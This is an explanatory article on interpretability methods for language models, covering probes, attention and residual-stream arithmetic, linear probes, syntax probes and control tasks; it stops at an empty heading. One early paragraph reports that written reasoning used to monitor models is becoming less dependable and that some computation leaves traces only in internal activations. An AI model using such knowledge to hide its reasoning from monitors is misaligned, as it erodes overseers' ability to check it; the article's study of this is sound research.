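# Probes and Transformer Circuits: First Methods for Reading What a Language Model Computes

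## What is there to read inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Developers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody plans the steps that take the trained model from a text to a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the weights and from the intermediate numbers the model computes.

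Two basic methods for reading what a language model computes are probing and circuit analysis. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's intermediate numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. In circuit analysis, a researcher looks for the components of the network that carry out one behaviour, and checks the finding by altering their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found a long list of properties that they could predict from models' internal numbers. Research on circuits developed from 2020, first in image models and then in language models. The survey adds that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a model.

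Developers monitor many models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For instance, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

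### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and its smallest version is often studied. An example in the documentation of TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining language models' internals, gives the model a prompt made of two clauses, "After John and Mary went to the store," followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to". A human reader expects "Mary" next, and GPT-2 gives " Mary" a probability of 70.07%.

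The computation starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000. Here each word and the space before it form one token, and the comma is a separate token. The library also adds a special marker at the front, for a total of 17 tokens. GPT-2's training texts did not start with such a marker, but according to the documentation, adding one often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

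The model then embeds each token by looking up its vector, a list of 768 numbers, in a table. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The two occurrences of " John" therefore start with the same token vector and differ only in their position vectors. The 17 resulting vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which is the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and every later layer reads from it.

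Twelve layers follow. Each contains an attention module, made up of twelve attention heads that work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. For position i it computes a weight A(i, j) for every position j up to and including i, and these weights add up to 1. It then adds to the residual stream at i the vector

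output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W h(j), summed over j ≤ i,

where h(j) is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix that fixes which part of h(j) the head copies and in what form. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the choice of positions and the choice of what to copy are separable; the two halves of a head that make them go by the names QK circuit and OV circuit.

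An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each one, and maps the results back to 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream. Researchers call the 3,072 intermediate values neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention modules mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts. The design enforces only one part of this division, since an MLP cannot move information between positions. The rest is a rule of thumb drawn from a number of studies.

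After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, the one for " to", by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. A gap of 3 between two logits therefore makes one token about 20 times as probable as the other. The logit for " Mary" is 18.09. As the TransformerLens documentation points out, a careful test of this behaviour would average over many such prompts.

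To produce a longer text, a program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Within a single run, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that in a transformer, the results of later layers can therefore get back to earlier layers only through the written text. A computation too long for the stack of layers has to go through text that people can read, while one that fits within the layers leaves traces only in the model's internal numbers.

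### The final vector as a sum

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector is a plain sum. Write e for the embedding at the last position, aₖ for what the attention module in layer k adds there, and mₖ for what the MLP adds. Then

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂).

Each aₖ is the sum of 12 head outputs. So, apart from some constant terms, the vector GPT-2 uses to predict " Mary" is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

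The unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum. If u is the unembedding matrix's column for " Mary", that token's logit is u · h = u · e + u · a₁ + u · m₁ + …. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this decomposition to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction.

The first term, e, goes straight from embedding to unembedding, a route Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. This path involves no other position, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". In the prompt about the milk, e depends only on the token " to" and its place in the sequence, so it would be the same if the sentence were about two other people. Information about Mary can reach the last position only through attention heads.

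The sum has two qualifications. First, GPT-2 rescales the vector before each module and before the unembedding, an operation called layer normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues show that this is a linear map plus a constant if one treats the scaling factor as fixed. But the factor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one contribution slightly changes the weight of all the others. Second, and more importantly, the sum gives only direct contributions. A head in layer 2 may add nothing useful to the logit for " Mary" directly but still supply something that a head in layer 9 uses.

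### Activations, directions and features

An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and token position while processing a text. The residual stream after layer 6 at the token " milk" is an activation, and so is the output of a single head.

There is little reason to expect each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream to stand for something on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special standing. There is more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to have a meaning, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. But Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated.

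Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is itself a vector in the activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives one number. Take a space of three dimensions and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The projection of the activation h = (3, 4, 3) onto d is

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 5.

The activation (4, −3, 3) has the same length as h, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. Suppose d is a direction for "furriness", the example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A projection of 5 would then mean that the model represents the input as strongly furry at this layer, and a projection of 0 would mean that it does not. The third coordinate does not affect the projection, so it can encode something else.

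The projection of a sum is also the sum of the projections of its parts. Suppose h is the sum of an embedding (1, 0, 2), an attention output (2, 3, −1) and an MLP output (0, 1, 2). Their projections onto d are 0.6, 3.6 and 0.8, which add up to 5, so most of the "furriness" at this point came from the attention module. The same arithmetic works in 768 dimensions.

A feature is a property that the model represents, and the linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features correspond to directions. Some of the evidence for it is older than transformers. In many models of word meaning, subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists this pattern alongside the success of linear probes. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every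 concept has a direction and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, from a weak version, in which only some concepts have directions. Under the strong version, a model may well have more features than dimensions. They count successful probes, and experiments in which adding a direction changed a model's behaviour, as support for the weak version. They also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on non-linear transformations, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

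Barez and colleagues formulate the hypothesis as two claims. The first is that the projection onto a direction measures how strongly a feature is present. The second is that adding or subtracting the direction changes what the model does. Evidence for the first is much easier to collect, but it does not establish the second.

### Decodable, used, computed

Suppose a projection of GPT-2's activations almost always distinguishes sentences that mention a shop from sentences that do not. A researcher can then ask three questions.

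- Is the property decodable? It is if a probe can predict it from the activations better than a suitable baseline.
- Is the property used? It is if removing or altering the information inside the model changes the output in question.
- By what steps does the model compute the property, or compute the output from it? An answer names components and what each passes on to the next.

Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the output in question. Information about the shop may not affect the prediction of " Mary" but may considerably affect the prediction of a word two sentences later.

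A system can contain information that it doesn't use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a thermometer carries information about temperature, as smoke does about fire. Suppose a house has an accurate thermometer on the wall and a boiler that runs on a timer. Anyone can read the temperature from the thermometer, but the boiler would run for just as long without it. In the house next door, a thermostat controls the boiler. The two devices may look the same and show the same number, so reading them doesn't reveal which one controls a boiler. Holding a lit match under each would reveal it, because only the thermostat would shut off the heating.

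Transformers have plenty of room for information they never use. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it, and that each attention head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. Information written in layer 3 can therefore remain until the last layer, and a probe can find it there even if no later component uses it.

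A linear probe can also miss a property that the model uses, because the model may hold it in a non-linear form. A probe's failure therefore does not show that the information is absent.

Philosophers who ask what makes something a representation draw much the same line between carrying information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023: a pattern of activations must bear information about a property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a general problem for probing that it relies on information when use is what counts, and adds that interventions can sometimes fix this.

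Evidence that a model uses a piece of information doesn't show the steps by which the model computes its prediction. We might establish that the last position in the milk prompt holds the name "Mary" and that the prediction depends on it, but still not know which attention heads moved the name there or how the model selected Mary over John, whom the sentence mentions twice.

### Observing and intervening

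Work on any of these questions usually starts with a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. The researcher runs texts through it and saves the activations. TransformerLens does this with a single command, which the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* demonstrates on GPT-2. The command returns the logits and a cache of almost every internal activation of interest, including the residual stream before and after each layer. For the milk prompt, the stream before the first layer and after each of the twelve layers comes to 13 vectors at each of 17 positions, or 169,728 numbers.

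For a probe, one would typically record the language model's activations at a single layer and position for, say, a thousand sentences. This gives a table of a thousand rows and 768 columns, with a label for each row. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines the classifier trained on this table as separate from the language model. The language model's weights are frozen during this training because otherwise a high score might reflect what the model had just learned from the labels.

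All of this is observation, because it doesn't change how the model runs. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation partway through the run, lets the later layers compute from the altered value, and compares the new output with the old. Users of TransformerLens can edit, remove or replace any activation. In the milk prompt, one could set a single head's output at the last position to zero and see whether the logit for " Mary" moves from 18.09. One can calculate that head's direct contribution to the logit from the recorded activations alone, by the arithmetic of the sum, but the intervention also captures the head's indirect effects through later layers.

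## How does a probe read a property from a model's activations?

English requires "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinets". To predict the verb, a language model needs some record of whether the subject is plural. A researcher can test whether GPT-2's activations contain such a record by training a probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural.

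### From labelled texts to a test score

The researcher first needs texts, say a thousand sentence openings like these two, each labeled 1 if its subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. If plural subjects mostly came with plural second nouns, a probe could score well just by reading whether the last word is plural, so half of the openings in each class should end in a plural noun.

The next choice is the layer and token position. A position in GPT-2 holds information only about its own token and earlier ones, so the researcher has to choose a position at or after the words that settle the property. The last word is an obvious candidate, but its activation also carries a lot of information about the word itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's Llama 2 models represent the truth of short statements, and read the activations at the full stop. When they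 used the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed their own cluster, whether true or false. A researcher can also combine activations from several positions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers the mean over all tokens, the maximum and several weighted averages.

The researcher then runs every text through the frozen model, records the activations and splits the examples into, for instance, 600 for training, 200 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. The test examples have to be new to the probe because each activation has 768 numbers, enough for a linear probe to almost always separate 600 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

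Closely related examples should also stay on the same side of the split. If "keys" is a subject in both the training and the test sentences, the probe may only have to recognise the word. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted the release dates of songs, films and books from activations, and for this reason kept each creator's works on the same side of the split.

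After fitting the probe, the researcher measures its accuracy, which is the share of test examples it classifies correctly, and repeats the procedure at every layer. With 200 test sentences, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little. Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" is 90% accurate.

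AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used AUROC to check their choice of layer in three current models. They had decided in advance to use the layer at about 44% of each model's depth, and that layer's AUROC, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

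A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Yonatan Belinkov, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low on its own. Some studies compare the probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common class, or with that of a probe trained on simpler word vectors. Others train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. For an upper bound, researchers have used human performance or a separate model trained directly on the task.

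### Three formulas for a linear probe

A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. The most common way to find them is logistic regression, which converts the projection of an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the direction w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², to limit overfitting. For a property with more than two classes, each class has its own direction, and a softmax replaces σ.

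The difference-of-means probe needs no search. If μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ that of the negative ones, then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score is θ · h.

The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

This direction ignores how widely the examples of one class vary. The covariance-corrected form takes that into account:

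score = (Σ⁻¹θ) · h.

The within-class covariance, Σ, is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. Multiplying θ by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. The result is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. If the within-class variation is the same in every direction, the correction changes only the length of θ.

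An invented two-dimensional example shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose four true statements have the activations (5, 1.5), (5, 0.5), (−3, 1.5) and (−3, 0.5), and four false statements have the negatives of these activations. The mean of the true points is (1, 1) and the mean of the false points is (−1, −1), so θ = (2, 2) and the threshold is 0.

Within each class, the first coordinate lies 4 away from its mean and the second 0.5 away. The variances are therefore 16 and 0.25. The two coordinates do not vary together, so Σ⁻¹ is diag(1/16, 4). Multiplying it by (2, 2) gives (0.125, 8).

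| True point | Score with (2, 2) | Score with (0.125, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1.5) | 13 | 12.625 |
| (5, 0.5) | 11 | 4.625 |
| (−3, 1.5) | −3 | 11.625 |
| (−3, 0.5) | −5 | 3.625 |

The false points have the same scores with the opposite sign. So the difference of means classifies 4 of the 8 points correctly, no better than chance, while the corrected direction classifies all 8 correctly. The difference-of-means probe still has an AUROC of 0.75, because the true point scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of a true and a false point. Moving its threshold from 0 to 8 would raise its accuracy to 6 out of 8.

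Logistic regression would also classify all 8 correctly. When a line can separate the classes and the penalty is very small, the direction that logistic regression learns approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that direction is (0, 1), almost the same as the corrected direction.

Real activations often have more dimensions than there are examples, and then Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ. A small λ keeps most of the correction, while a very large one brings the direction close to the difference of means. In the example, λ = 8 gives roughly (0.083, 0.242), which classifies 6 of the 8 points correctly.

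The uncorrected direction θ is still useful because it describes how the activations differ between the classes, even though it separates them badly. Adding (2, 2) to any of the four false points gives one of the true points. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss this direction when another feature overlaps with the one being probed. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions.

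### How the score changes with depth

According to Belinkov's review, studies from 2015 that probed fixed word vectors may have been the first of this type. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier at every layer of a deep network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system.

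They mainly probed image classifiers, including ResNet-50, in which each block adds its output to a running representation, much as a transformer's layers do. The probes predicted the image's category, which was also the network's task. Their error fell from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once between consecutive blocks, by one percentage point.

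Alain and Bengio explain this result by distinguishing how much information a layer contains from how easy that information is to extract. By information theory, later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer computes its output only from the output of the one before, but they can make the information easier to extract. A printout of a photograph's bytes contains everything in the photograph, but a person reading it could not spot a lion. A linear probe measures how much of the information a linear classifier can extract. In a language model, the limit on information applies only to all positions together, because attention can bring information from other positions to any single one.

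In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio probed a network before training, with its weights still random, and found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers. Random transformations can make a property easier to read, so later studies often use an untrained network as a baseline.

### Syntax trees as distances

Researchers who first probed language models mostly looked for grammatical properties, many of which were labels on single words, such as parts of speech. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a whole parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef is the one out of food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear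 in a row. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away from it.

The structural probe is a matrix B that maps activations into a new space. For words i and j, it predicts the number of links between them as a squared distance:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖².

Hewitt and Manning fitted B to hand-parsed sentences by minimising the average difference between this number and the true number of links. For a new sentence, they built a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance, called the minimum spanning tree.

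The probe uses squared distances because they worked better in practice, and a small case suggests why. If a word has three dependents, each dependent is one link from the word in the parse tree and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible. With squared distances, the word can be at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance is then 1 from the word to each dependent and 2 between any two dependents, as the tree requires.

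The probe did best on layer 15 of BERT-large, a 2018 Google transformer that uses the text on both sides of each word. The trees it predicted from that layer contained 82.5% of the correct links, while linking each word to the next gives 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed word vectors from an older model called ELMo through a layer with random weights, reached 59.8%. Much of the score was therefore available without any trained use of context, but about 23 points required it. Mapping BERT's 1,024 dimensions to more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results further.

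Distances are the same in both directions, so they don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To recover this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe that predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of B h(i). It identified the root word in about 90% of sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extended the method to the type and direction of each link, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined both kinds of probe on newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the original design with 64 dimensions. It fits one probe at each point along the residual stream and scores every grammatical relation separately, because an average over all links can hide large differences between relations.

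### Places and dates

A probe can also predict a quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets with between about 20,000 and 40,000 names each: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City, historical figures with their year of death, creative works with their release date, and newspaper headlines with their date of publication. They ran each name through Llama 2 models of three sizes and recorded the residual stream at its last token. With the activations as the rows of a matrix A and the coordinates or dates as the rows of Y, they fitted a ridge regression, which minimises

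‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², with the solution W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

They report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the mean gives 0. For comparison they trained a non-linear probe, a small MLP with 256 neurons. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results on unseen names at 60% of the model's depth were:

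| Dataset | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Creative works | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP improved the score by at most 0.015 and sometimes lowered it. Larger models scored higher. In each model, scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

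Gurnee and Tegmark point out that, despite the probe's R² of 0.911, the model might represent only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then assign each country's direction the latitude and longitude of that country, and the geography would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and then predicted the locations of places in it. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places' predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, and add that a hierarchy of regions could still explain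 the result.

They also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions. In the smallest model, fixing one such neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves and curved surfaces to activations from two of the same datasets, which allows for representations of time and space that bend through many dimensions.

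### Why most probes are linear

Linear probes are still among the simplest and most widely used tools for finding concepts in language models, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They are quick to train, and Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A linear probe also gives researchers a direction that they can compare with the model's weights or use in an intervention.

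The main argument for linear probes is that they are less able than powerful probes to compute the property themselves from the words in the text. When a probe does this, a high score reveals little about the language model. Linear probes can still memorise, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare their accuracy on the real labels with their accuracy on random ones. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

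Some researchers disagree with the preference for simple probes. According to Belinkov's review, Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most complex probe available, because a weaker one can only underestimate the amount. Voita and Titov proposed measuring both how well a probe predicts the labels and how complex it has to be to do so. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since the total amount of information is different from the amount that is easy to extract.

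A linear probe can fail to detect a property that the activations encode. Suppose that a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly, but the property is present exactly when the product of the two coordinates is positive. An MLP probe can learn this kind of rule.

A second reason to go beyond the simplest design is that the relevant information may sit at a few tokens in a long text. The linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) average w · h over all positions, so every token counts equally. An attention probe has two directions, q and v, and computes

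score = Σ α(s) · (v · h(s)), summed over positions s,

where the weights α(s) are the softmax of the projections q · h(s). The first direction selects the tokens that matter and the second reads them.

Attention probes can be much more accurate than linear probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used both to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would finally give to multiple-choice questions. The linear probe was right 31.85% of the time and the attention probe 87.98%. A third probe, trained on random labels, scored 28.24%, which the paper takes as evidence that the attention probe reads the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself. This evidence is weak, because a probe trained on random labels can't learn to predict the real answers even if it is capable of working them out. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Attention probes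 raised the accuracy of detecting truth from about 78% to 84%, but using them to steer the model barely changed its results on mathematics and coding tasks.

### Why should a linear readout work at all?

Linear probes succeed even though a transformer contains many non-linear operations. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose an explanation based on the architecture. An attention head copies a linear function of the residual stream, and the logits are also a linear function of it. If a later component reads a feature through such a map, it receives the value w · h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Texts with the same value of the feature must then have the same projection onto w, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in the same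 subspace for every text.

The theorem assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, because it covers only "communicable" features, which a linear map can recover by definition. It therefore describes the form that linearly readable features take but does not explain why a model has so many of them.

An experiment gives the idea some independent support. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Without a linear output layer, the model evidently did not have to make its results linearly readable. In some training runs the linear probe succeeded anyway, so the output layer cannot be the only cause of linear structure. Saurez and colleagues note that their account may not apply to the half of an attention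 head that determines where to attend, because that half is not linear. They present it as a complement to a 2024 account by Yibo Jiang and colleagues, which attributes linear structure to next-token prediction and the way gradient descent works.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that an exponential number of features can be both stored and read linearly, although there is a gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can achieve. Each neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it acts as one linear probe. There are far fewer neurons than potential features, which suggests that a layer does more than pick out features one by one.

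Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from the way a representation might combine its parts. A plain sum of concept vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks bind each content, or filler, to a position, or role, by multiplying two vectors, and then add up the products:

H = f(2) r(1st)ᵀ + f(1) r(2nd)ᵀ + f(7) r(3rd)ᵀ.

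If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u whose product with r(2nd) is 1 and with the other two is 0. Multiplying H by u leaves only f(1), the content of the second position. This operation is linear, so linear probes should work if activations have this structure.

To test the proposal, Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to activations and calculated probe weights from the fit instead of training them on labels. In three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the constructed probes largely matched trained ones at identifying the subject, verb and object of sentences. All the sentences followed one template, "the … will … the …", so the study doesn't show how well the approach works on ordinary text. Zhang and McCoy also tested older recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. At some positions in the sequences, neither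 trained nor constructed linear probes could fully recover the number, even though the networks did their task perfectly.

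## Does a probe's accuracy come from the model or from the probe?

Suppose a probe labels every word in a text with its part of speech and gets 97% of them right. The language model may have computed the parts of speech. Or the activations may contain little more than the words themselves, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "of" a preposition. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

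### Random labels that a probe can only memorise

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang train it a second time on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they do this as follows.

1. List all the word types in the texts. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
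3. Give every occurrence of the word this tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowledge of English doesn't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises well can still score highly.

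Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. They trained their probes on activations from the first recurrent layer, using about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

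The probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. The extra weights raise its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, but they let it learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of this ability and barely lowers accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. The large probe's selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

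A less selective probe may sometimes be the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word depends on, with a control task in which every word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy on the real task from 89.0 to 92.3, but the larger probe scored 93.0 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo may hold some information about syntax in a non-linear form, in which case a researcher might reasonably accept the lower selectivity.

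### Why selectivity reverses the ranking of two layers

Several studies had found that probes identify parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this, but selectivity gave the opposite order. They also tested an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The results for linear probes were:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
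|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The reversal comes from the random tags, on which the second layer is 6.0 points worse than the first, compared with 0.6 points worse on real tags. The second layer is further from the word embeddings, so a probe cannot identify the word as easily. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the first layer's small lead on real tags may come from the probe recognising words rather than from the layer representing parts of speech better. By the same reasoning, the second layer's score is stronger evidence that the layer represents parts of speech than the untrained layer's score is, although the two are only 0.3 points apart.

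A high score on random tags shows that the probe can identify words, but not that it relied on that ability when it learned the real tags. Hewitt and Liang also write that every probe was more selective on the second layer, but their linear-style probe for dependencies had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

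I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The difference between them is the information R carries about the property. No probe's average loss in bits can be below H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) never overestimates this information, apart from sampling error. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate.

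The argument's second step undermines probing itself. The model computes R from the sentence S, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S), the same limit that Alain and Bengio noted for successive layers. If the model gives every sentence different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the two quantities are equal. In that case, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so total information can't show what training achieved.

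Pimentel and colleagues also object to how Hewitt and Liang build control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

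Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing BERT with a baseline that discards context, such as fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the best on fastText left 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse, which should be impossible, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. So even the most powerful probes they could train partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

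### Replies in terms of ease of extraction

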